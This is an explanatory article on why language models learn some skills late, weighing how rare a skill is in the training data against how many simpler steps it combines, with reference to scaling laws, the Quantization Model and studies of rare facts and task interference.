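# Why some AI skills are learned late: rarity in training data versus compositional depth

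## What it means for a skill to be learned late

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns skills such as translating, recalling facts, adding numbers and writing code by training on an enormous body of writing. Some skills appear early and in small models, while others appear only after much more text, a longer training run or a larger model. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the late skills rarely come up in the training text, and another is that they depend on many simpler skills, all of which the model must learn first. The two explanations lead to different expectations about what further spending on larger models will achieve. Researchers use "skill" loosely; here it means any ability that lowers a model's error on some recognisable part of its data or tasks.

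### Training, loss and scaling laws

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Each adjustment is made on a batch of text and is called a training step. A large run has many steps and usually goes through most of its text about once.

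Loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 4.6 if the model gave the token a probability of 1%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and zero if it gave 100%. Researchers report a model's loss as the average over a large sample of text.

A scaling law is an empirical formula that links this average to the resources spent on training. An early one, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), used the size of the model and the number of training steps. The form now in common use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

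L = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L0 is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained model with N parameters would have, and the third is the extra loss from finite training. The five constants come from the fit. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses the same formula.

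The original constants were a little off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure and found that the 2022 fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had spoiled the printed values. Their refit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the size penalty is 0.357 and the data penalty is 0.356. The loss is therefore about 2.53, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 8% on the right token (as a geometric mean). With ten times the text, the data penalty falls to 0.153 and the loss to 2.33. With unlimited text, the data penalty would vanish but the size penalty would remain, so the loss could not fall below 2.17. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens reaches a loss of 2.13.

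Compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the larger run uses a hundred times as much compute as the first. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should increase N and D in about equal proportion.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because the formula was fitted to finite runs, and "unlimited text" lies far outside them. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that the two-variable formula often fits measured losses much worse than other methods do and has little theory behind it. It is still a convenient way to see that data and model size affect loss differently.

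### Three senses of "late"

A skill can be learned late within a single training run. To measure this, researchers save snapshots of a model during training and test each one. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters roughly every 20 billion tokens. They counted a skill as learned at the first snapshot where accuracy on its task passed a fixed threshold. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on strings of letters, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last skills they learned.

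A skill can also be late in the sense that a model acquires it only if the developer supplies more data. In a run that passes once through its text, this is nearly the same as needing more training steps, because every step brings new text. When a run repeats the same text, extra passes add steps without adding information, and the model will not learn a fact that is missing from the text, however long the run. A snapshot from the middle of a long run also differs from a finished model trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the snapshot has higher loss, because it has not yet benefited from the smaller adjustments the training program makes towards the planned end of a run.

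In the third kind of lateness, a small model fails to acquire a skill that a larger one acquires. This comparison alone doesn't show that the skill requires a larger model, since the small model might catch up with more text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) calls a gap in loss between a small and a large model "learnable via data scaling" if the small model would close it given unlimited data, and "learnable via model scaling" if some of the gap would remain. In the example above, the gap is 0.40. Unlimited text would close about 0.36 of it, and the last 0.04 would need more parameters. Huang and colleagues note that the power law may not hold out to infinite data, so they treat this argument as motivation and test it separately.

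A skill can be learned late in terms of data, model size or training steps, and a mechanism that explains one kind of lateness may not explain another. Suppose a model must meet some minimum number of examples before it learns a skill. That explains why the skill needs more data, but a larger model trained on the same text will not get more examples. Suppose instead that each skill takes up a certain number of parameters and the model is full. Then the skill needs a larger model, and more text will not add parameters. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents the best-known version of the rarity explanation, has to make a separate assumption for each case: a threshold number of examples for data, a fixed number of parameters per skill for size, and slower learning of rarer skills for training steps.

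Compositional depth could also make a skill late in two ways: late within a training run, or out of reach for small models. If a model has to learn addition before multi-step sums, that explains their order within a run, but not why a small model could never learn the sums. A shortage of layers might explain that, because a model that must answer without writing out intermediate steps has a fixed number of layers, and a long calculation may not fit into them however much text the model has seen.

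### Frequency and compositional depth

The frequency of a skill is the share of the training data in which it is useful, and a skill with a low frequency is rare. For example, recalling the town where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born takes only one step, a look-up, but it helps predict the next token only in the few passages that mention the botanist's birth. If that happens at one token in a billion (an invented figure), a training run on 20 billion tokens includes about 20 chances to learn the fact, and a run on 200 billion includes about 200.

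Compositional depth is the number of simpler skills or steps that a model must combine in sequence to perform a skill. To answer (3 + 4) × 6 − 5 immediately, with no written working, a model must compute 3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 6 = 42 and 42 − 5 = 37 internally. Each of these steps is common in text, but doing all three in a row is difficult. The example excludes written working because writing out 7 and then 42 before answering, a practice called chain of thought, turns each step into a separate and much easier prediction.

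Depth is harder to measure than frequency because the number of steps depends on what counts as a single step. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, suggests that a network can probably store a table of tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would need. On that view, the network first memorises 3 + 4 as a fact, as it would a person's birthplace, and adopts the general method only when there are too many different sums to store. Liu and colleagues built composite tasks by chaining simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. They describe these steps as a feature of their own design, and the model may divide the work differently.

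Compositional depth can delay a skill even when frequency is held constant. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, with each length equally common, and scored only the final answer. The model mastered the shortest expressions first and the longest last. The control for frequency is good but incomplete, because there are far more possible long expressions than short ones. Any particular long expression is therefore rarer, so long expressions would also be harder for a model that relied on memory.

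### How smooth loss hides sudden skills

Emergence is the sudden appearance of a skill as scale or training time increases. A model fails at a task through a long stretch of training, or across several sizes, and then begins to succeed within a short interval. Part of the suddenness may come from scoring answers as wholly right or wholly wrong, a disputed point that belongs with the discussion of the arithmetic of long chains. Liu and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the crossing of an accuracy threshold, so a slowly improving skill can also eventually count as emergent.

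The average loss usually falls smoothly even when a model learns each skill suddenly, because it combines the effects of many skills. If each of a thousand skills cuts the average loss by 0.001 at the moment the model learns it, and those moments are scattered over the training run, the loss falls by 1 in a thousand tiny drops that look like a curve on a graph.

Wang and colleagues tested this on real text by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracking the loss on individual tokens in a fixed sample. Most of the change in a token's loss happened in one short stretch, when it dropped from one plateau to a lower one. The drops had nearly the same shape across tokens and differed mainly in their timing. When the researchers gave every token the same average drop and kept only its timing, they could still reproduce the slope of the total loss curve. They found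 the same pattern in two further sets of runs, one varying the amount of data and the other the size of the model. The pattern therefore appears for all three senses of "late", but the same tokens may not be late in each sense, or for the same reason.

Describing each token's loss as falling in one drop is a simplification. Wang and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped curve to each token's loss, which captures the largest drop and smooths over the rest. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that the loss on most tokens improves at several scales, which they took as a sign that most predictions draw on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the total loss among groups of similar examples and found sudden improvements that were not visible in the total. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden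 Training Dynamics* (2025) makes a similar case for grammar.

A skill can get worse while the loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows Pythia 160M, a small open model with published snapshots, on a task with two possible answers. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.734 to 2.677, while its accuracy on the task dropped below random guessing and then recovered.

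A single skill also has very little effect on the average loss. Suppose a model learns the botanist's birthplace, and its loss on the relevant tokens falls from 7 to nearly zero. If those tokens are one in a billion, the average falls by about 0.000000007. If doing three-step sums without writing out the steps helps on one token in a million, and the loss there falls by 5, the average falls by 0.000005. Neither change would be visible on a loss curve, so the curve could not show that the first skill was late because it was rare and the second because it was deep.

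The overall shape of the loss curve does not help much either, because loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. The power law in word frequencies (the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to k raised to a negative power) is therefore not enough to show that rarity causes the power law in loss. Barkeshli and colleagues trained models to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points, data with no power law, and the loss still fell as a power law in both data and model size. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied artificial languages generated by layered rules. For next-token prediction, the layering produced a power law even when every rule was equally common. Making some rules much rarer than others changed the details of the curve but not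 its long-run exponent.

Measuring when a model learns each token helps, but does not settle whether rarity or compositional depth delays learning. Wang and colleagues found that models learn rare tokens late, and also tokens they can predict only from a long stretch of preceding text. These two properties may well be correlated in natural text.

### Two explanations and the next tenfold of compute

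On the rarity explanation, predicting text requires an immense number of skills whose frequencies follow a power law, and a model learns each one once it has seen enough examples. The skills learned late are the rarest ones. Recalling a little-known botanist's birthplace is a clear example, since nothing about it is difficult and adding a few hundred pages about the botanist to the training data would probably make the model learn it earlier. Ten times more compute allows training a larger model on more text, and that model learns additional skills, each useful less often than the one before. Progress of this kind should be fairly steady, and the average loss should be a reasonable guide to it.

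According to the composition explanation, a model learns a skill late because of what the skill is built from. A sum that never appears in the training text is a clear example, since its parts appear throughout the text. "Composition" covers two mechanisms. In one, the model can already perform every step, but each step sometimes fails and the errors compound along the chain. A modest gain in step reliability (the chance of getting a single step right) can then take the model from almost always failing a long task to usually completing it. In the other, some steps are prerequisites, simpler skills that the model needs before it can learn the next one with a reasonable amount of training. A tenfold increase in compute may then produce no visible improvement while one prerequisite is missing, and a cluster of new skills soon after the model learns it.

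## Rarity: skills learned in order of how often they are used

The simplest model of the rarity explanation has no neural network, only a program that memorises a table. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) calculated how fast this program's errors fall as it sees more data. He found that they fall as a power law if some items are much rarer than others, as is true of words.

### A learner that only memorises

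A simple model has an endless list of items, each with one right answer. Item k appears in the data with probability f_k. The learner stores every item it sees along with the answer. It gives the stored answer when an item comes up again and makes an error when an item is new.

Suppose the learner has seen P examples, drawn independently. The chance that none of them was item k is (1 − f_k)^P, and the chance that the next example is item k is f_k. The learner errs on item k only if both things happen, so its expected error is the sum over all items:

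error(P) = Σ f_k (1 − f_k)^P

Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, with f_k proportional to k^−(1+a), where a > 0. When f_k is small, the chance that an item is still unseen, (1 − f_k)^P, is close to e^(−P·f_k). This chance is 0.005% for an item expected to have appeared ten times and 90% for an item expected to have appeared 0.1 times. The learner therefore knows nearly every item with a frequency well above 1/P and hardly any with a frequency well below it.

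The boundary lies at the item k* whose frequency is about 1/P. Since k*^−(1+a) is proportional to 1/P, k* is proportional to P^(1/(1+a)), and this is how the number of items learned grows with data. The error is roughly the combined frequency of everything beyond k*. Adding up k^−(1+a) from k* onwards gives a total proportional to k*^−a, and substituting for k* gives

error(P) ∝ P^(−a/(1+a))

Take a = 1, with f_k = 1/(k(k+1)). Item 1 makes up half of all examples, item 2 a sixth and item 3 a twelfth. After 10,000 examples, item 10 has come up about 90 times and item 100 about once, while item 1,000 has only a 1% chance of having come up at all. The learner has met about 176 different items and errs on 0.89% of new examples. Hutter's formulas give these values for a = 1 and for a = 0.1, where the rare items carry far more of the total weight:

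| Training examples | Items learned, a = 1 | Error, a = 1 | Items learned, a = 0.1 | Error, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 8.9% | 84 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 176 | 0.89% | 5,600 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,771 | 0.089% | 369,000 | 34% |

With a = 1, the learner learns ten times as many items from a hundred times more data, and its error falls to a tenth. With a = 0.1, it learns 66 times as many items from the last hundredfold increase in the table, but its error only falls from 51% to 34%. Each new item is needed so rarely that learning hundreds of thousands of them has little effect on the average error. For English word frequencies, a is close to zero, so language is nearer to the second case.

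How the error falls depends on the power law in the frequencies. If the data contained only m equally common items, the error would be about e^(−P/m), which falls exponentially. If the frequencies themselves fell exponentially with rank, the error would fall as 1/P, much faster than the loss of any large language model. Hutter also tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book. The error followed a power law fairly well at first and then fell faster, because a book has a finite vocabulary.

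Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believed it captured a true reason for scaling with data. The learner doesn't generalise, so seeing 3 + 4 doesn't help it with 4 + 3. It also has unlimited storage, so the model doesn't account for the effect of network size.

### The Quantization Model

Michaud and colleagues extended the argument from stored items to skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a procedure. They proposed three hypotheses. First, what a network must learn breaks down into separate quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. Second, a well-trained network learns quanta in order of how much they reduce the loss, so a larger training run only takes it further down a fixed list. Third, the frequencies with which the quanta help prediction follow a power law.

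If learning a quantum always lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that use it, the most frequent quanta are the most useful. A network that has learned the n most frequent quanta still has extra loss on examples that use the others. When f_k is proportional to k^−(1+a), that extra loss is proportional to n^−a, by the same sum as in Hutter's model. Michaud and colleagues tried other assumptions about how much each quantum lowers the loss and still got power laws, in some cases with a small logarithmic correction.

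The three assumptions about size, data and training steps mentioned earlier then determine n:

- With a fixed number of parameters per quantum, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the extra loss falls as N^−a.
- With a threshold number of examples, the last quantum learned is the one that only just reaches it, so n is proportional to P^(1/(1+a)) and the extra loss falls as P^(−a/(1+a)).
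- With a learning time proportional to 1/f_k, the exponent for training steps is the same as for data.

In Hutter's model, the threshold for learning something is a single example. A higher threshold makes the learning curve less noisy, because learning no longer depends on one chance appearance in the data.

These rules make a prediction that can be tested without finding any quanta. If the loss falls with size as N^−a, it should fall more slowly with data, with exponent a/(1+a). Michaud and colleagues compared published exponents and found the results too messy to support or contradict the prediction. The later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is weak evidence against it, since Barkeshli and colleagues doubt the fitted formula itself. The refit's exponent for size is 0.348, which should give 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366, so the loss falls faster with data than with size.

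### Tests on artificial skills

To test whether a network can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a data set of 500 skills. Each skill is to tell whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a 100-bit string is odd or even. The positions differ from skill to skill, and another 500 bits indicate which skill applies. A network that uses only two of the three positions does no better than guessing, so partial progress barely improves its predictions. The frequencies of the skills followed a power law with a = 0.4.

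The researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer. The loss on each skill stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for common skills than for rare ones. The average loss over all 500 skills fell smoothly. The researchers saw the same pattern when they varied the number of examples or the width of the network, though the results for width were noisier.

The exponents matched less well. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. One reason is that rare skills took less extra time than expected, with the number of steps proportional to f_k^−0.81 rather than to 1/f_k, but correcting for this would only raise the prediction to about 0.35. The list of skills also ends at 500, so the remaining loss approaches zero near the end of the list and the curve steepens, as it did for Hutter's book. For data, the number of skills learned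 grew roughly as P^(1/(1+a)), as predicted, but the loss fell faster than predicted for small values of a. The exponent for size was too low for small a and too high for large a. Michaud and colleagues suspected that a larger network also trains better, besides having room for more skills.

The Quantization Model assumed that learning time is proportional to 1/f_k. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived this rule for the same odd-or-even task in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, one in each of two layers. Training changes each parameter in proportion to the other's size, so a weak skill grows along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, and levels off when the error on it is gone. Each skill is updated only by its own examples, so its growth rate is proportional to its frequency,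 and a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn.

From this, Nam and colleagues obtained the same exponents as the Quantization Model, a/(1+a) for time and data and a for size. They also derived an exponent for compute when it is divided optimally between size and time, which means training just long enough to learn the last skill that fits into the network. Time is then proportional to N^(1+a), and compute, which is size times time, to N^(2+a). Since the loss falls as N^−a, it falls with compute as the power a/(2+a). That is slower than for size or data alone, because added compute has to be split between a larger network and longer training.

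They then checked the model against real networks. They trained a two-layer network on one skill and adjusted the model to match it. The adjusted model closely predicted when a network would learn each of five skills of different frequencies. In this set-up, a network needed about 800 examples of a skill and about four hidden units to learn it. Michaud and colleagues had not given a value for this threshold. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, also learned the skills at times proportional to 1/f_k.

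This is good evidence that rarity can make skills appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. It is weaker evidence about language, because in this task every example uses exactly one skill and no skill helps with another. Even here, Nam and colleagues found that networks did worse than the model predicted when they had very few examples of a rare skill, perhaps because they treated those examples as noise in the more common skills. Such interference, where updates from some skills overwrite another, is a reason why rare skills may need a larger network even when storage space is not the limit.

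### Looking for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in Pythia, a family of open language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. Across the six smallest models, loss fell with size as N^−0.083. If the theory holds, a = 0.083 and the frequency of the quanta should fall with rank as k^−1.083.

To count quanta, the researchers needed a way to tell when two predictions use the same skill, so they compared gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token lists how a small change in each parameter would change that loss. If a model makes two predictions with the same internal mechanism, their gradients should point in similar directions. They computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted confidently and correctly, measured how similar each pair of gradients was, and clustered the tokens by that similarity.

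Many clusters made sense. In one, every token continued a sequence of numbers, such as the next number in a numbered list. In most of the others, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason. Cluster size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08.

Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more and called the agreement very rough. Their caution was justified, because the same method gave about −1.1 on the odd-or-even task, where they knew the true slope was −1.4. The difference between 1.08 and 1.24 also has a large effect on the predicted loss. Ten times more data removes about 16% of the loss that scaling can remove if a = 0.083, but about 36% if a = 0.24, so a measurement that cannot distinguish these values is a weak test of the theory.

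Another problem is that the sample includes only tokens that the smallest model predicts well. This makes sense for a method that looks for mechanisms the model already has, but it means the clusters contain only skills learned early. The slope for late-learned skills, the ones the theory is supposed to explain, is therefore an extrapolation.

### Evidence from rare facts

Facts are easier to study than skills in general, because a researcher can count how often a fact appears in the training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training data of several model families for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than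 55% of those with 10,000.

Models might do worse on rare questions because those questions are harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human answers to a second set of questions and found that people did best on the rare ones. This is only partial evidence against that explanation, because the people had the relevant text in front of them. As a stronger check, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, which the model had answered badly from the start. The experiment shows that training on the relevant documents causes the model to know the answers. It does not show how accuracy depends on the number of documents, because it removed all of them at once.

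The BLOOM figures are also hard to reconcile with a single threshold. A model that learned every fact at, say, 100 documents would go from failing to succeeding around that point, but BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points over a thousandfold range of document counts. Part of this gradual rise comes from how the documents were counted. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Facts may also differ in how many mentions a model needs to learn them, in which case frequency affects how likely a model is to learn a fact rather than determining when it does.

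Newer studies find the same trend with better counts. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorts questions by how many verified documents in the training data of nanochat, a small open model, contain the answer. On two question sets, accuracy more than doubled between answers found in one to five documents and answers found in 51 or more. Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the model was given a passage containing the answer. Recall should matter little in that case, so some of the effect may come from general familiarity with the subject or from easier questions. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact each time the two names it links appear in the same sentence, then trains new models on the counted text so that the number of times each model has seen a given fact is known.

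People and places go by several names, and a model may know a fact under one name and miss it under another. It is therefore not always clear whether to count how often the person or place appears or how often each name does. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Pythia-12B's accuracy rises with the frequency of both the person or thing and the particular name used in the question, and that the frequency of the person or thing matters more. Real models seem to fall somewhere between Hutter's learner, which would treat each name as a separate item, and the Quantization Model, which would treat all the names as one quantum.

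*LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts a model learns and forgets during training, using mention counts that allow for different names for the same entity, and concludes that frequency alone does not determine either. When a fact first appears in training also seems to matter. Forgetting is hard to reconcile with the Quantization Model, in which a network only adds skills, in order of how often they are used.

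In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether the references were real. In 37 of the 38 models, the quality of the references rose with the number of works on the topic. Among the 16 models of known size, size was the stronger predictor. It explained 42% of the variation alone, and adding the number of works raised this to 60%.

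Smith and colleagues also compared the citation counts of the papers that the models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. The larger model recalled more of the less-cited papers, as the Quantization Model predicts.

The study has several limitations. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they used the number of published works as a stand-in for frequency. Popular topics may also be easier because a model asked for any ten references on a topic like climate change can choose famous ones. Smith co-founded the service that graded the references, although his co-authors carried out the comparison with human graders. The study is also correlational, as its authors acknowledge.

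### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that Hutter and Michaud and colleagues derive a power law in the loss by assuming that frequencies follow a power law. Independent evidence supports that assumption for words and facts. Smith and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.23 for the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts and called its closeness to Michaud and colleagues' 1.24 striking. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 1.24 has an error of at least 0.2 and the Quantization Model itself predicted 1.08. The exponent Smith and colleagues measured also varied by field, from about 1 in broad fields to between 3 and 4 in narrow ones.

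Another reply is to derive the power law instead of assuming it. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, a summary posted on an online forum, proposes a theory based on percolation, the branch of physics that studies how random links join points into clusters. In one regime, the theory produces separate clusters with power-law sizes, which serve as the quanta. In another, the data forms one large, smooth structure and the quanta disappear. The theory therefore gives a reason for the assumption only if natural language falls into the first regime.

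Either way, the loss curve cannot confirm the assumption, because Barkeshli and colleagues and Cagnetta and colleagues obtained power laws without it. Better evidence for the rarity explanation comes from counting how often facts appear in the training data and checking which ones a model knows.

The models also treat skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the quanta may form a network of dependencies, and the Domino model, which is built on prerequisites, starts from this criticism. Even if skills depend on one another, sorting them by frequency can still put them in the right order. Every use of long division is also a use of subtraction, so subtraction must be at least as common and already comes first in the list. But the rarity models would get the timing wrong. If a network cannot make progress on long division until it can subtract, the examples of long division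 it saw before then were largely wasted, and it will learn long division later than the skill's frequency suggests.

This is a minor problem for facts, since knowing where one botanist was born does not help a model learn where another was born. It is more serious for skills with many parts, where two equally common skills could be learned at very different times.

Another objection is that nobody has a satisfactory list of quanta. Some of the clusters in Pythia have no clear interpretation, and the method assumes that each token depends on one quantum, although Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens seem to depend on several. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues' work on individual tokens gives some support for discreteness, because the loss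 on a token changed mostly in one short stretch of training. But a token is not a skill, and several skills might improve together.

The lack of a list matters most for prediction. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a future ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. For a botanist's birthplace, a forecaster could count the documents that mention it. For three-step arithmetic without written working, the forecaster would first have to decide whether to count three-step sums, which are rare, or single steps, which are very common. The two counts would give very different dates for when the ability is learned.

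## Why rare skills can need a larger model as well as more data

The rarity models clearly explain why a rare skill needs more data, but they explain less well why it might need a larger model. The Quantization Model assumes that every skill takes a fixed number of parameters. A small network usually has room for any one rare skill, and this assumption does not explain why training fills that room with something else. Huang and colleagues proposed an explanation, worked it out in a simple mathematical setting and then tested it in language models.

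### The part of the data that a small model never learns

Their argument starts from the size penalty in the scaling law, which remains even with unlimited text. With the refitted constants, the penalty is 0.357 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.160 for one with 10 billion, so with unlimited text the larger model's loss would be about 0.20 lower. Loss is an average over tokens, so the larger model must be better on at least some of them, however much text the smaller one sees.

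Even if the power law extends that far, the argument does not show which tokens account for the gap of 0.20. The gap could come from 4% of tokens on which the small model's loss is higher by 5, or from a slightly higher loss on every token. Only the first would mean that the small model lacks particular skills.

### Ranking features by their usefulness

Huang and colleagues studied what a small model leaves out by using a mixture of 32 regression tasks, in which a network predicts numbers instead of words. Each example is a list of 1,024 random numbers with a tag identifying its task. Each task has its own features, which are quantities the network must extract from the list to answer correctly. A feature's strength is the error that remains on the task if the network lacks that feature. In most runs, about 62% of the examples came from the most common task and about 0.06% from the rarest.

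The network first compresses the 1,024 numbers into N numbers, where N is its width, and then computes the answer from those. All 32 tasks share the compression step, so their features compete for N places. Keeping a feature lowers the average error by

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Huang and colleagues proved that the lowest average error comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility.

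Suppose that a common task makes up 90% of the examples and is complex, with four features of strength 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A rare task makes up the other 10% and is simple, with one feature of strength 1. (These numbers are invented.)

| Place | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.27 |
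| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Rare task, only feature | 0.1 × 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |

A network of width 3 learns most of the common task and none of the rare one, while a network of width 4 learns all of the rare task before it finishes the common one. The narrower network could do the rare task, which needs only one unit of width, but learning it in place of the common task's third feature would raise the average error from 0.19 to 0.27. More examples would not help, because they don't change any of the numbers in the table.

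If the rare task were as complex as the common one, its four features would have utilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A network would then need width 5 to start learning it and width 8 to finish.

Training does not always find the best solution, so Huang and colleagues compared the ranking with trained networks. In the simplest version, each of the 32 tasks had a single feature, and the k-th most common task should have needed a width of k. They tried 17 widths from 1 to 64 and found almost exactly that. When they made the common tasks simple and the rare ones complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still predicted the loss on each task. Even after training ten times longer, for a million steps, the error on tasks too low in the ranking stayed near that of always guessing the average.

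Complexity here means the number of features that account for 90% of a task's answer, which ranges from 2 to 12 in the widest comparison. None of the features is built from another, so the setting has no counterpart to a chain of steps or a prerequisite. It shows that tasks with many parts need more capacity, but not that they need greater depth.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends up. Huang and colleagues explain how it gets there through interference between tasks.

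The smallest case is a network with two tasks and one place, which can hold any mixture of the common task's feature and the rare task's feature. The angle θ describes the mixture, from 0° for entirely common to 90° for entirely rare. A common example reduces θ by about η sin 2θ, and a rare example increases it by the same amount, where η is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. The mixture therefore drifts towards whichever task comes up more often. When θ is small, G common examples in a row multiply it by about e^(−2ηG). With η = 0.01, about 82% of θ remains after ten common examples, 14% after a hundred and almost none after a thousand. In a network with two places, each place specialised in a different task, and the network kept the rare task's feature.

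A similar process occurs in larger networks. While a network still makes sizeable errors on common tasks, those errors cause large updates to the shared parameters, which also store what the network learned from the last rare example. By the time the next rare example arrives, little of that learning is left, and the network has to start again. Huang and colleagues call this an "update-and-forget loop".

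A wider network can hold nearly everything the common tasks require, so its errors on them become small, and so do the updates those tasks cause. Huang and colleagues proved an upper limit on these updates that is proportional to the square root of the remaining error, so if the error falls to a hundredth, the limit falls to a tenth. What the network learns from each rare example can then accumulate. In their experiments, the shared layer held the rare task's features only at chance level until the remaining common-task error fell below the predicted threshold, and then the amount rose steeply.

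If forgetting between examples is the problem, the gaps between rare examples should matter even when their total number stays the same. To test this, Huang and colleagues left the rarest task out of training for a number of steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same in every run. With batches of 512 examples, a gap of 64 steps meant about 20 rare examples at once, and a gap of 1,280 steps meant about 400.

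Longer gaps between injections left networks of every width worse at the rare task, but the decline was much steeper in narrow networks. Narrow networks learned some of the task right after each injection, then lost almost all of it before the next one, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Networks of intermediate width learned the task only when the gaps were short. Hutter's memorising learner would not show this effect, because its performance on an example depends only on whether that example has appeared before.

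The decline may also be partly due to a cap on the size of each training update, which kept a batch with 400 rare examples from having twenty times the effect of a batch with 20. But the cap applied at every width, so it does not easily explain why the narrow networks lost so much more.

### Injecting invented tasks into language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with the software behind OLMo, an open family of models. They used five sizes, which they label 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and up to 210 billion tokens of text. The models differ mainly in width, though the smallest has 8 layers and the others have 16.

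It is hard to count how often a natural skill comes up in training text, because the same skill appears in many wordings. The researchers avoided this problem by inventing two tasks and inserting examples of them into the training text at a chosen rate. They picked 100 random words and assigned each a number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these words are followed by "pony" if the first stands for the smaller number and by "provisional" otherwise. In the modular addition task, the third word stands for the sum of the first two with any hundreds dropped, so the words for 70 and 50 are followed by the word for 20. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers used half for training and half for testing, so a model that only memorised the training pairs would fail the test.

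The frequency of the tasks ranged from 7.8 × 10^−3, or roughly 1,000 examples per batch, to 2.4 × 10^−8, or one example every ten batches. At a frequency of 2.4 × 10^−7, each batch of about 4 million tokens contained one example of the comparison task, or some 50,000 over a full run.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and they also did well on the test pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when the task was frequent enough. Grokking is a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to finding the general rule. Each model also learned the comparison task earlier when it was more common. The task's place in the order of learning was consistent with those of two natural skills whose frequency the researchers had estimated: completing sums such as "x + y =", and predicting a larger number after "it has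 increased from x to".

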